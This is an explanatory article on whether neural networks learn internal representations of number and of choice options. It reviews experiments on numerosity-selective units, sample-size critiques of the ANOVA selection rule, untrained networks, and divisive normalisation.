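# Can artificial neural networks represent options and count objects? What the experiments show about learned internal representation

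## What would it mean for a network to represent a number or an option?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that does long chains of simple arithmetic, using settings learned from examples instead of chosen by a programmer. Networks label photographs, write text and play games. Some of these tasks seem to require quantities that nobody programmed in, such as the number of objects in a picture or the relative value of two moves. Researchers can read every number inside a network while it runs, but they need experiments to tell whether one of those numbers stands for "six" or "the left-hand option".

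Psychologists met this problem first, in animals. In the early 1900s a horse named Clever Hans tapped out the correct answers to sums with his hoof. As *The Social Relevance of Numbers* recounts, most scientists believed in him until it emerged that he did no arithmetic and stopped tapping when his questioner unwittingly gave him a cue. Otto Koehler began systematic tests on jackdaws, budgerigars and pigeons in the 1930s. Much later, neuroscientists recorded single neurons in monkeys, crows and people that respond most strongly to a particular number of dots. Others recorded from monkeys making choices. *Representation of Accumulating Evidence for a Decision in Two Parietal Areas* (de Lafuente, Jazayeri and Shadlen, 2015) describes neurons whose firing follows the evidence as it builds up for one possible eye movement or another. For AI researchers, the puzzle was that a program that plays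 good moves might compare several candidates, or might have learned to go straight from the position to a good move. The two can look alike from outside, just as Hans's tapping looked like arithmetic.

### What is inside a network

A *unit*, or artificial neuron, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results, adds a constant (the *bias*) and passes the total through a simple function. One common function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's *activation*, a term also used for the list of these numbers across a layer. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) give a toy example in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*. A unit for "human" receives 0.98 from a unit for two legs, 0.76 from a unit for hair on the head, and 0.17 from a unit for paws. With weights of 12.7, 10 and 0.2, the total is about 20.1,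 and a bias of −9 leaves an activation of about 11.1. The unit for "dog" has a large weight only on paws. Its total is about 3.1, and its bias of −5 makes that negative, so its activation is zero. Donner and colleagues rightly call this a cartoon, because real units seldom have such tidy labels.

Units are arranged in *layers*. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel, the output layer holds the answer, and the *hidden* layers lie between them. The weights are random before *training*. Training means repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (Yang and Wang, 2020) walks through the standard exercise, in which the examples are images of handwritten digits and the network has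 ten outputs, one for each digit.

Those ten outputs exist by design. A network that sorts pictures into "one dot", "two dots" and "three dots" has a unit for "three" because an engineer put it there, and a network that picks between two buttons has an output for each button for the same reason. The presence of these units doesn't show how the network gets to its answer. The interesting representations form before the output layer, where nobody specified what each unit should represent.

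A *convolutional network* suits images. It applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so a detector for a dark blob works equally well in every corner, and later layers combine such detectors over wider areas. This is convenient for counting: add up a blob detector's activations over the whole image and the total grows with the number of blobs. (It also grows with other things, which is where the trouble starts.)

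A *recurrent network* has connections that loop back, so its internal state at each time step depends on both the current input and the previous state. Yang and Wang describe a task in which animals watch a cloud of jittering dots and report its overall direction. In the version for networks, the input is a stream of noisy numbers, positive when the evidence favours A and negative when it favours B. The network must output the sign of the average at the end, so its state has to retain information about earlier inputs.

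Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are *transformers*. A transformer cuts its input into *tokens* (words, parts of words, or patches of an image) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the *residual stream*. Every layer reads this list and adds to it, in two steps. First *attention* brings in information from other tokens' lists, then a small ordinary network, the *MLP*, reworks each list on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplified form, with *H* for the stream as it enters the layer:

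*U* = *H* + attention(*H*), and then new *H* = *U* + MLP(*U*)

Because each layer adds its output to the stream, a quantity that one layer writes can still be readable many layers later. But the number of layers is fixed, so a model that gives a *direct answer*, without first writing out any reasoning, can't loop over the items an arbitrary number of times.

### Estimating and counting

*Numerosity* is the number of items in a display, regardless of their size, shape or spacing. Counting adds items one at a time to a running total, so it takes longer with more items but is exact if done correctly. Estimation judges the whole display at once and is approximate. Nieder (2020), in *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, reviews the evidence that macaques estimate. They respond about as fast to many dots as to few, though slightly faster to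 one or two, and they make no extra eye movements when there are more dots. People are fast and nearly exact with up to three or four items. Psychologists call this *subitizing* and still disagree about whether it needs a separate mechanism.

When an animal estimates number, how well it tells two numerosities apart depends on their ratio. This is *Weber's law*. Suppose a system can tell two displays apart only if the larger has at least a quarter more dots. It can separate 8 from 10 and 16 from 20, but not 16 from 18, even though 8 and 10 also differ by two. The *size effect* is that pairs with the same gap get harder to tell apart as the numbers grow. The *distance effect* is that if one number stays fixed, pairs get easier as the other moves away from it, so 8 against 16 is easier than 8 against 10. An internal scale that follows the logarithm of the number would produce both effects. On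 such a scale, 8 and 10 are as far apart as 16 and 20, about 0.22, while 16 and 18 are only about 0.12 apart.

The *Weber fraction* is the smallest difference in number that a subject can detect, divided by the starting number, so a smaller fraction means greater precision. For displays of roughly 4 to 30 dots, Nieder reports an average of 0.55 for two macaques, 0.55 for twenty human adults who had no time to count, and 1.42 for two crows. At 0.55, a subject can only just tell ten dots from fifteen or sixteen. Precision increases with age. According to Zorzi and Testolin (2018), in *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, newborns need a ratio of 1:3 to tell two numbers apart, while six-month-olds can manage 1:2, ten-month-olds 2:3, and children of two and a half 3:4.

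Finding the signatures of number sense in a network's errors is weak evidence that the network has a sense of number. Lorenzi, Perrino and Vallortigara (2021), in *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, describe an experiment with bees trained by the usual methods to discriminate number. Further tests showed that the bees relied on continuous cues in the displays, and that such behaviour can reproduce those signatures.

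### Options and decision variables

An *option* is one of the alternatives among which a system can choose. Someone may supply the list (press left or right), or the system may generate candidates itself, as a chess program does. The acts available to an agent are distinct from the way the agent represents them. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines somebody deciding whether to eat a berry that is in fact a blueberry but could, for all she knows, be poisonous. The act open to her is eating a blueberry, but if she evaluates it under that description, she wrongly ignores the risk of poison. Similarly, the rules of a game determine which moves are legal, but it takes an experiment to learn whether anything inside a game-playing network distinguishes all those moves or only the one it is about to play.

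A *decision variable* is an internal quantity that summarises the case for the alternatives and determines the choice. Gold and Shadlen (2007), in *The Neural Basis of Decision Making*, illustrate it with two coins, a fair one and a trick one that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it until she can say which it is. She keeps a running total from toss to toss, adding log(0.6/0.5), or 0.182, for each head and log(0.4/0.5), or −0.223, for each tail. She answers "trick coin" when the total reaches log 19, about 2.94, and "fair" when it falls to −2.94, which keeps her error rate to about one in twenty. After seven heads and three tails the total is only 0.6, so she keeps tossing. Even if every toss landed heads, she would need seventeen tosses to reach an answer.

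The firing of neurons in the monkey brain fits this scheme. In *Decision-making with multiple alternatives*, Churchland, Kiani and Shadlen found that firing rates started lower when monkeys chose among four directions than when they chose between two, but reached a common level by the end of the decision.

The coin-tosser's total, though, only measures how far "trick" is ahead of "fair", so it doesn't measure either one separately. *Multialternative Neural Decision Processes* (Baldassi, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to longer menus by giving each pair of alternatives its own decision variable, so those numbers are all comparisons too. A network could therefore choose well without carrying a separate quantity for each option. When options differ in worth, researchers distinguish the *offer value*, the worth of one option, from the *chosen value*, the worth of whichever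 option the system picks. Finding a decision variable inside a network doesn't show whether the network also represents offer values.

### Three claims of rising strength

In machine learning, "representation" can mean almost anything between a network's input and its output. In that sense, a network that processes numbers or options trivially represents them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets four stricter conditions: the internal state must carry information about the feature, the system must be able to exploit that information, doing so must enable robust behaviour that concerns the feature, and the state must play a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Carrying information isn't enough because a system can use a state without exploiting the information in it, just as someone can mop up spilled milk with a map of Toronto without using its information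 about the city's streets.

For numbers and options it helps to split this into claims that get harder to establish:

1. **The quantity is decodable.** A researcher with access to the activations can recover it.
2. **The network carries it separately from quantities that vary with it.** For number these include total dark area, dot size and density. For the value of an option, they include whether the network is about to pick it.
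3. **The network uses it to produce its output.** Change the quantity inside the network, and the answer changes to match.

The first claim is too easy to establish unless one adds a condition. Technically, activations carry information about number if knowing them reduces uncertainty about the number at all. The raw pixels of a photograph pass that test perfectly because they determine how many objects are in view, but nobody would say that the photograph has counted them. Decodability is worth reporting only when a *simple* procedure can do the decoding.

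Yetman also discusses the philosopher Harding's criterion that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Yetman drops this requirement, arguing that the same map can lead to reliable success or reliable failure depending on how its owner reads it. That may be right as philosophy, but the possibility of error is still very useful in experiments. Researchers can make the internal state wrong on purpose and check whether the network makes the mistake they would predict.

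### The tools

A *tuning curve* plots a unit's average activation against the number of items shown. If the curve only rises or only falls, the unit is a *summation unit*. A curve may also peak at some number, say four, and drop away on both sides. A *numerosity-selective unit* is one whose activation changes with numerosity but, by a stated statistical test, not with the type of display. (Whether such units turn up in networks that were never taught to count is the next question.)

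A *linear probe* is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity from a network's activations, usually by finding a weighted sum that tracks it. They keep the probe simple so that it doesn't do the counting itself. The probe is a *readout* added from outside, and the network's own readout, the step that turns its activity into an answer, may use different information.

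To test whether a network uses the information it holds, researchers have to change its activations. *Ablation* removes a unit, or a direction of activity across many units, by setting it to zero or to its average value, and researchers then check what the network can no longer do. *Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) demonstrates patching on a network that classifies sounds. While the network processed a recording of rain, the researchers replaced the activations of one early module with those from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed to "vacuum cleaner". The same method can be used with dots, by patching activations from a six-dot run into a three-dot run and checking whether the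 answer becomes "six". Interventions tend to pick out fewer places in a network than probes do. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that only a small number of places held the probed information in a form that affected the output. Ablation and patching can also give misleading results.

### A unit that sums dark pixels

A unit that only adds up the dark pixels in an image could appear to count dots. If every dot covers 20 pixels, a researcher can fit a probe that divides the unit's activation by 20 and get the correct number. If she then changes the dot sizes, the same probe will give wrong numbers because the unit's activation depends on the total dark area.

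| Display | Pixels per dot | Unit's activation | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dots | 20 | 60 | 3 |
| 6 dots | 20 | 120 | 6 |
| 3 dots | 40 | 120 | 6 |
| 6 dots | 10 | 60 | 3 |

The probe makes no errors on the first two displays. But six small dots and three large ones can have the same total area, and then the unit's activation is the same for both. With the sizes in the last two rows, the probe gets the order backwards.

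Suppose that this unit sits inside a network and drives its answer, and that the researcher never varied the dot size. The tuning curve rises steadily with number, and the probe reads the number without error. Ablating the unit ruins the network's performance, and patching in an activation of 120 during a three-dot run changes the answer to "six". Every test gives a positive result, even though the network is measuring ink. The interventions show that the network uses some property the unit carries, but researchers can identify that property only by choosing displays that separate number from alternatives such as ink. A test of the third claim therefore means little until the second is established.

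Equalising the total area still leaves other cues to number. For round dots with a fixed total area *A*, the combined length of their outlines is 2√(π*An*), where *n* is the number of dots. Going from three dots to six therefore lengthens the outlines by a factor of √2, or about 41%, so a unit that sums edges would pass the equal-area test. Nieder points out that no single display can hold every such property constant. The usual remedy is to build several sets of displays, fix a different property in each, and check that the response to a given number stays the same across all the sets.

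## Do networks that were never taught to count contain units tuned to number?

Stoianov and Zorzi (2012), in *Emergence of a 'visual number sense' in hierarchical generative models*, trained a network with two hidden layers on 51,200 black-and-white images, each with up to 32 objects of varying area in random places. Training only adjusted the weights so that the network could reconstruct each image from its hidden activations. This is a form of *unsupervised learning*, which means that the images had no labels, including labels for the number of objects.

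Some units in the deeper layer came to track the number of objects anyway. Zorzi and Testolin describe them as summation units whose activation depended little on the objects' total area. A readout trained on these units followed Weber's law and was about as precise as a human adult. Units in the first hidden layer act as small filters that respond to local contrast. The deeper units add up the activations of many such filters and use a second signal, which tracks total area, to correct the sum for object size.

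These images differed in only a few ways, and the number of objects was one of the main ones, so it isn't surprising that representing number helped the network reconstruct them. Training a network on photographs of dogs and necklaces would be a harder test.

Zorzi and Testolin also found hints that these units might need little learning. They repeated the experiment with contrast filters built into the first hidden layer and random weights in the second. Before any training, 23 units in the second layer followed number and not area, and training raised the count to 62. They then looked for units with a preferred number, using a statistical test from research on monkeys, and found 108 before training and 135 after. They warned that if a unit's preferred number is the smallest or largest one tested, its response may only fall or only rise as the number grows, so a summation unit can be mistaken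 for a tuned one.

### Number detectors in an object recogniser

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a convolutional network on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories by the most prominent object in each. The network correctly named the object in 49.9% of new photographs, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The researchers then removed the layers that did the naming and examined the last convolutional layer, which has 37,632 units (768 filters, each applied at 49 positions in the image).

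They showed this network dot displays with 16 different numerosities: 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30. The displays came in three types:

- **Standard:** circular dots of roughly equal radius.
- **Constant area and density:** dots with a total area of 1,200 pixels and an average spacing of 90 to 100 pixels, whatever their number.
- **Varied shapes:** circles, rectangles, ellipses and triangles, arranged so that (for numbers above four) the outline around the whole group was always a pentagon of the same circumference.

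Nasr and colleagues used seven images of each type for each number, or 336 in total. They took this sample size from experiments on monkeys.

To pick out units, they used a *two-way analysis of variance*, or ANOVA. It splits a unit's activation into parts:

activation = overall average + effect of number + effect of display type + interaction + leftover scatter

The *interaction* is how much the effect of number differs between display types. For each of the three effects, the test gives a *p-value*, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the true effect were zero. Nasr and colleagues called a unit numerosity-selective if the p-value was below 0.01 for number but not for display type or the interaction. Of the 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) met this criterion.

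These units had peaked tuning curves. A unit that responded most strongly to four dots responded less to two or six, and less still to twenty. The preferred numbers covered the whole range, though very unevenly. One dot was the favourite of 1,110 units and two dots of another 826, so those two numbers account for more than half of the total. Each of the numbers from 12 to 26 had fewer than 60 units. The curves for larger numbers were broader, but on a logarithmic scale their widths were nearly constant, as Weber's law would suggest. (Two milder kinds of compression fitted about as well as the logarithm, so the data favour a compressed scale without settling which one.)

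The method itself produces part of this pattern. Sorting units with random activations by the number at which each is most active, then averaging each group, gives every group a peak at its own number. But sorting can't produce the gradual slopes on either side of the peak, which require activation that changes smoothly as dots are added. Units that respond to number would show this, but so would units that respond to the total length of the dots' outlines.

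Nasr and colleagues also argued that summation units played no part. They found that only 0.5% of the units in the layer were summation units, and that removing them changed the tuned units little. But they defined summation units narrowly, as units that passed the ANOVA rule, preferred either 1 or 30, and had a tuning curve for which a straight line explained more than half of the variation. A unit whose activation was proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of dots, would have counted as a tuned unit instead. Its activation falls at every step from 1 to 30, but a straight line explains only about 46% of its variation over these sixteen numbers. Of the 3,601 units, 1,243 preferred 1 or 30, while 0.5% of the layer is only about 190. Some of the other units that preferred 1 or 30 may have had curves that only fell or only rose, which is the case that worried Zorzi and Testolin.

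### Where the 81% came from

Nasr and colleagues also reported that the selected units could be used to judge whether two displays contained the same number of dots with 81% accuracy, where chance was 50%. A second, small network trained for this task made the judgements. It took the activations of the 3,601 selected units as input and had 16 hidden units and two outputs, "match" and "no match". They trained it on labelled pairs drawn from 4,800 dot images, then tested it on new ones. They kept the object recogniser's weights fixed throughout.

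The added network's errors showed the expected distance and size effects. When it answered wrongly, the selected units' average activation at their preferred number was 91% of its level on correct trials. This links the selected units to the added network's answers, but a link was almost inevitable because those units were its only input.

The object recogniser had a thousand outputs for kinds of object and none for number. So we can conclude from the 81% only that number can be decoded from these units. Nasr and colleagues did not compare the selected units with an equal number of units that had failed the test, so we don't know whether the selected units are especially good for decoding number.

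A few weeks before their paper appeared, DeWind (2019), in *The number sense is an emergent property*, had reported similar results for another network trained to recognise objects. Some units varied with number but not with the size or spacing of the items, and judgements of which display had more items followed the same curves as those of people and animals. The activation patterns for different numbers were also in numerical order. DeWind inferred that animals' number sense may have "come for free" with the evolution of a visual system for recognising objects.

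### The sample-size critique

In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) set out to show that the number detectors were an artefact. They applied the same ANOVA rule to the same kind of object-trained network, but varied the number of images per condition (one number in one display type) from 5 to 100. The share of selective units was only about 2% with 20 images instead of 7, and zero with 80.

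Zhang and Wu then tested the same network with random weights and no training. With seven images per condition, 12.8% of its units passed the test, more than in the trained network. The tuning curves of these units also resembled those of monkey neurons. As in the trained network, the share fell as they added images.

Zhang and Wu concluded that the sample had been far too small for a network with so many units, and that the object recogniser had no number sense. The reviewers of their paper, *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, considered the earlier analysis flawed and the new demonstration important, according to the conference's summary of their opinions (NeurIPS, 2020).

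The random network undermines one part of the original claim. If a network with random weights has at least as many selective units as a trained one, learning to recognise objects can't be why those units exist. It's easy to draw the wrong conclusion from the argument about sample size.

### What the selection rule picks out

With 37,632 tests, some units will pass by luck, and the expected number is easy to work out. Suppose that neither number nor display type has any effect on the units. A given unit then has a 1% chance of a significant result for number, a 99% chance of a non-significant one for display type, and a 99% chance of a non-significant one for the interaction. If the three tests were independent, the share that passed all of them would be

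0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98%, or about 369 units.

Nasr and colleagues found 3,601 units that passed the test for number, nearly ten times as many as the 1% expected to pass by chance. The 1% is approximate, because ANOVA assumes roughly bell-shaped scatter, and units that are often exactly zero don't have that. The units also resemble one another, since each filter appears at 49 positions. This makes the number of false positives vary more from one set of images to the next, but it doesn't raise the average. False positives therefore do not explain the 9.6%.

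False positives don't explain the decline either, because the false-positive rate of a test like this doesn't depend on sample size. If none of a layer's units responded to differences between the displays, about 1% would still pass by chance, whether the test used 7 images per condition or 80. Zhang and Wu found none, which is fewer than chance should produce. Apart from units that stayed silent throughout, a whole layer can fail the test only if nearly every unit responds detectably to display type, or to number in a way that depends on display type.

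Most tests select units that show a detectable effect, so larger samples let more units through. This rule also requires two effects to be undetectable, which is easy to satisfy with a small sample because almost nothing is detectable. Suppose a unit's average activation drops by two standard deviations between one dot and thirty, where the standard deviation measures its scatter among images of the same condition. The unit also responds more strongly to one display type than to another, by 0.15 standard deviations. A simple comparison of those two display types would go as follows.

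| Images per condition | Images per display type | Standard error of the difference | Size of the 0.15 difference, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 112 | 0.134 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 320 | 0.079 | 1.9 |
| 80 | 1,280 | 0.040 | 3.8 |

A difference of about 2.6 standard errors is significant at the 1% level, so the unit would typically pass with 7 or 20 images and fail with 80. The unit responds strongly to number and weakly to display type in every row. It fails with 80 images because the larger sample makes the weak effect detectable.

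Zhang and Wu refuted strict invariance, the idea that about a tenth of the units respond to number and are completely unaffected by how the dots look. Nasr and colleagues had mistakenly treated a failure to detect an effect, with seven images per condition, as evidence that there was none. Zhang and Wu's critique does not refute sensitivity to number. Counting the units that passed the test for number alone would have separated sensitivity from invariance, but Zhang and Wu plotted only the share that passed all three tests. A better rule would use the size of each effect, for example by requiring that number explain many times more of a unit's variation than display type does. More images would then make the estimated share of such units more precise without pushing it towards zero.

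Sensitivity is a much weaker claim, however, and units that only sum ink or outlines can show it. Such units would respond to number differently in different types of display, as Zhang and Wu's result implies most units do. The same doubt applies to the monkey neurons, since neuroscientists select them by the same rule from similarly small samples.

### A network trained to count

Zhang and Wu also trained a network of the same design to identify number, using 9,600 dot images and one output for each of the sixteen numbers. It classified 95.6% of new images of the same kind correctly. By the ANOVA rule, 68.4% of the units in its last convolutional layer were numerosity-selective, and about 60% still were with 100 images per condition.

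This is good evidence for their side, because it shows that the rule doesn't inevitably give zero in large samples and that a network can have many units with no detectable response to display type. But the training rewarded ignoring display type, since the training set included all three types and six dots had to produce the answer "six" in each.

The invariance was also fragile. When Zhang and Wu made the sizes of the objects vary 50% more than in training, accuracy dropped from 95.6% to 64.2%. The decline was steepest for large numbers:

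| Number of objects | Accuracy with more varied sizes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% |
| 4 | 88.3% |
| 10 | 68.7% |
| 20 | 58.0% |
| 30 | 36.3% |

Under these conditions the share of selective units fell to zero at 100 images per condition, as it had in the object recogniser. Zhang and Wu attributed the network's poor performance to this. But its 64.2% accuracy was far above the 6.25% expected from guessing among sixteen answers, and it was nearly perfect for a single object. Since a network with no selective units by this rule still got most answers right, the zero in the object recogniser can't show that it contained no information about number. The experiments also don't support the paper's broader claim that purely data-driven networks cannot learn an abstract notion of number. They show that one network, trained on a narrow range of dot sizes, performed poorly outside that range.

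### How random weights can produce tuned units

Zhang and Wu considered number detectors in an untrained network absurd, and took them as proof that the analysis was broken. Gwangsu Kim and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, treated the same observation as a discovery in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, published in January 2021. In an earlier conference abstract, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Jang, Kim and colleagues describe making their network by shuffling the weights of the filters within each convolutional layer of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. Shuffling destroys whatever patterns the filters had learned but keeps the weight values that training produced.

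KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), the university's own account of the work, reports that the units' tuning curves obeyed Weber's law. Their activations also supported comparisons of number when total area or dot size was misleading. Kim and colleagues traced the tuned units to earlier layers, where some units' activity only increases with number and others' only decreases. A later unit that combines input from both kinds can respond most strongly to an intermediate number.

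For example, suppose one unit's response falls as the number of dots increases, reaching zero at four, while another's stays at zero up to four dots and then rises. A unit in the next layer receives both responses, each with a weight of −1, and has a bias of 2.

| Dots | Falling unit | Rising unit | Next unit: 2 − falling − rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
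| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last column is a tuning curve that peaks at four and is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Nobody needs to choose these weights. Among tens of thousands of random combinations, some will produce curves roughly like this one, with peaks at various numbers. Many others will draw mostly on one kind of unit, and their curves will only rise or only fall as the number increases.

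This seems to contradict Nasr and colleagues, who removed the summation units and still found tuned ones. The difference is probably due to their narrow definition, which counted a unit as a summation unit only if display type had no detectable effect on it. Only 2.3% and 0.9% of units in the layers just before the last met that definition. A unit whose response rose steadily with number but also changed a little with dot size was left in place, and could still feed the tuned units.

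The mechanism makes number tuning in a random network unsurprising. It also makes the tuning less impressive, because the mechanism works whatever quantity the rising and falling units measure. If they respond to the total length of the dots' outlines, the later unit will be tuned to a particular total length, and its curve will still peak at some number of dots.

Studies have continued to find number-selective units in untrained networks. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 7.7% of units in an untrained AlexNet were selective for number, compared with 5.7% in a trained one, though tuning was sharper after training.

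### Units that prefer zero

The original team came closest to replying in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021), which doesn't address Zhang and Wu's objection but does use more images. The 600 displays showed zero to four dots in the same three types, with 40 displays per condition. Of the 37,632 units in the object-trained network, 3,939 (10.47%) were numerosity-selective. The share Zhang and Wu found had already dropped to about 2% with half as many images.

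The two results aren't directly comparable, though. A blank display is always the same image, so the network's response to it would never vary and there would be no scatter for the ANOVA to use. Nasr and Nieder therefore added random noise to the outputs of all the convolutional units. Noise increases the scatter within each condition, which makes a slight effect of display type harder to detect, whereas the extra images make it easier. They also changed the range of numbers. The 10.47% is therefore further evidence that the original 9.6% wasn't peculiar to one set of dots, but it doesn't establish strict invariance.

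About 20% of the selective units responded most strongly to the blank display, and their activation fell steadily as the number of dots rose from zero to three. Nasr and Nieder interpret this as a sign that the network places zero at the start of a number line, next to one. These units can be described more simply as summation units whose activation falls as number increases, tested over a range that starts at zero. A blank image also has no edges and none of the brightness that dots add, and no set of control images can equalise those properties with the other displays. The gradual fall from one dot to three is less easily explained by total area, which was constant in one of the display types, but outline length would still explain it.

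Nasr and Nieder's test of whether the units matter has the same limit as the 81%, because it measured the answers of a separate classifier and not those of the object recogniser. They trained the classifier to name the number of dots from the selected units' activations, and it was right 84.6% of the time, where chance was 20%. When they set all the zero-preferring units to zero activation, the classifier became worse at recognising blank displays. Silencing an equal number of other units did not make it worse. So the zero-preferring units carry information about blanks that the others don't replace, at least for a classifier that had learned to rely on them.

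Nasr and Nieder also examined their network before training and found that 16.91% of its units were selective for number. Almost a third of those preferred zero. Preferred numbers bunched at the two ends of the range, as one would expect if many units' responses only rose or only fell as number increased. The average responses were much more variable than in the trained network. Nasr and Nieder concluded that training makes the representation more mature, and they no longer presented training on objects as necessary for it to exist.

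### A re-test with everyday objects

The object recogniser might still have represented the number of real objects and failed only on dots, since it had learned from photographs, which look nothing like dots on a plain background. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025) tested this in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, using computer-generated images of everyday objects such as bottles, milk cartons and doughnuts. They trained networks like that of Nasr and colleagues to name the objects, to report their number, or to do both. For the ANOVA they used 16,000 images, 1,000 for each of the sixteen numbers. They replaced the three types of dot display with three sets of images: familiar objects that shrank as their number grew, familiar objects that didn't, and objects that the networks had never seen.

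| What the network learned | Selective units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| To name objects | 147 | 0.39% |
| To name objects and report their number | 71 | 0.19% |
| To report the number of objects | 19 | 0.05% |

All three shares are below the 1% that chance alone would produce if the units' responses did not depend on the images. As with Zhang and Wu's result of zero, this implies that almost every unit responded in some way to which set an image came from. Very few units would be expected to pass such a strict test, with so many images and objects that were new to the networks.

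The network in the last row, which learned only to report number, had the fewest selective units, and those preferred 28 or 30. Yet it did its task well, scoring 0.64 on familiar objects, where 1 is perfect and guessing among sixteen numbers gives about 0.06. It also did well on unfamiliar objects, though not as well. The object-trained network had more selective units, but over 70% of them preferred the number 1, and decoders trained on its activations recovered number poorly.

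Brandes and colleagues may go too far in concluding that learning to recognise objects is not enough to give a network a representation of number. They cite Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024), who recovered number from a network trained on objects in *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*. The decoders in that experiment had to distinguish only six widely spaced numbers, whereas those of Brandes and colleagues had to distinguish sixteen close ones, which may explain the disagreement. According to Brandes and colleagues, Chapalain's team also found that decoding improved when they left out the numerosity-selective units.

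That is possible because number doesn't have to be represented in the selective units. Suppose one unit's activation equals the number of dots plus their total area, and another's equals the total area alone. With enough images, the ANOVA rule rejects both units, since both change with the type of display. Yet subtracting the second activation from the first always gives the exact number of dots.

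## Is the signal really number, and what does training add?

The total area of the dots in a display equals their average area times their number, and the region they cover equals the space per dot times their number. *Significant Inter-Test Reliability across Approximate Number System Assessments* points out that these relations hold by definition, so when the number changes, at least one other quantity in each relation must change too. Suppose a display has ten round dots of 100 pixels each, spread over a region of 10,000 pixels. The table shows four ways to reach twenty dots.

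| Display | Area of each dot | Total dot area | Total outline | Space per dot | Region covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dots | 100 | 1,000 | 354 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 dots, same dot size and region | 100 | 2,000 | 709 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 20 dots, same total area and region | 50 | 1,000 | 501 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 20 dots, same total outline and region | 25 | 500 | 354 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 20 dots, same dot size and spacing | 100 | 2,000 | 709 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

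Each of the four keeps two columns fixed and changes the other three. The remaining cues to number can be strong. *Data describing the accuracy of non-numerical visual features* reports a correlation of −0.89 between the area of each item and the logarithm of number in a commonly used set of displays with constant total area. Current tests of models that take in both images and text have the same problem. In one condition of *NumerosityVLM* (2026), the objects stay inside a boundary of roughly fixed length, so they get more crowded as their number grows.

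Using several types of display rules out reliance on any single cue, but a system could still combine cues, as people seem to do. In *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation*, Gebuis and Reynvoet (2012) used displays in which no single visual property predicted number, and people's estimates still shifted with those properties.

A better method is to vary number, size and spacing across displays, then use regression to estimate the separate influence of each on a response. Researchers define *size* as the area of each dot times the total dot area, and *spacing* as the region covered times the space per dot. They choose displays so that the three properties are uncorrelated on logarithmic scales. For example, doubling the number at constant size divides each dot's area by √2 and multiplies the total dot area by √2.

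Total outline is the hardest cue to separate from number in this scheme. Its log is three-quarters of the log of number plus a quarter of the log of size, plus a constant. If number and size are perpendicular axes, total outline increases in a direction only about 18° from the number axis, compared with 45° for total area.

### Dividing by nearby activity

Park, Huber and Serences (2022) showed in *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* how a signal close to number can arise without training. Their model has a single layer of *centre-surround filters*. Each filter adds up the brightness in a small patch and subtracts the brightness around it, so it responds to a bright spot on a darker background. Every point of the image has six filters, each a different size, and the model sets negative totals to zero.

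The summed response of all the filters tracked total dot area, rising equally with number and with size. It hardly changed with spacing, because small filters respond more when dots are far apart and large filters respond more when dots are close together.

Park and colleagues then added *divisive normalisation*, which divides each filter's response by the activity around it:

*R*ᵢ = *D*ᵢ² / (1 + Σⱼ *η*ᵢⱼ *D*ⱼ²)

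Here *D*ᵢ is filter *i*'s response before division, *R*ᵢ is its response afterwards, and *η*ᵢⱼ is a weight that shrinks as the distance between filters *i* and *j* grows. The exponent 2 is one of several values they tried. Neuroscientists find this kind of division throughout the cortex.

A simplified example shows why it helps. Suppose the dots are too far apart to affect one another, and a single number, *D*, stands for all the activity a dot causes. After division, each dot contributes *D*²/(1 + *D*²).

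| Display | *D* for each dot | Sum without division | Sum with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 small dots | 3 | 30 | 9.0 |
| 10 larger dots | 6 | 60 | 9.7 |
| 20 small dots | 3 | 60 | 18.0 |

Division makes each dot contribute nearly 1 whatever its size, because a larger dot causes more activity but also increases the number its activity is divided by. Without division, ten larger dots and twenty small ones give the same sum.

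In the full model, Park and colleagues found that the summed response to displays of 5 to 20 dots, relative to its baseline, rose much more steeply with number (slope 0.577) than with size (0.065) or spacing (0.032). The response rose roughly with the logarithm of number, so it would produce Weber's law if the noise in the decision were constant.

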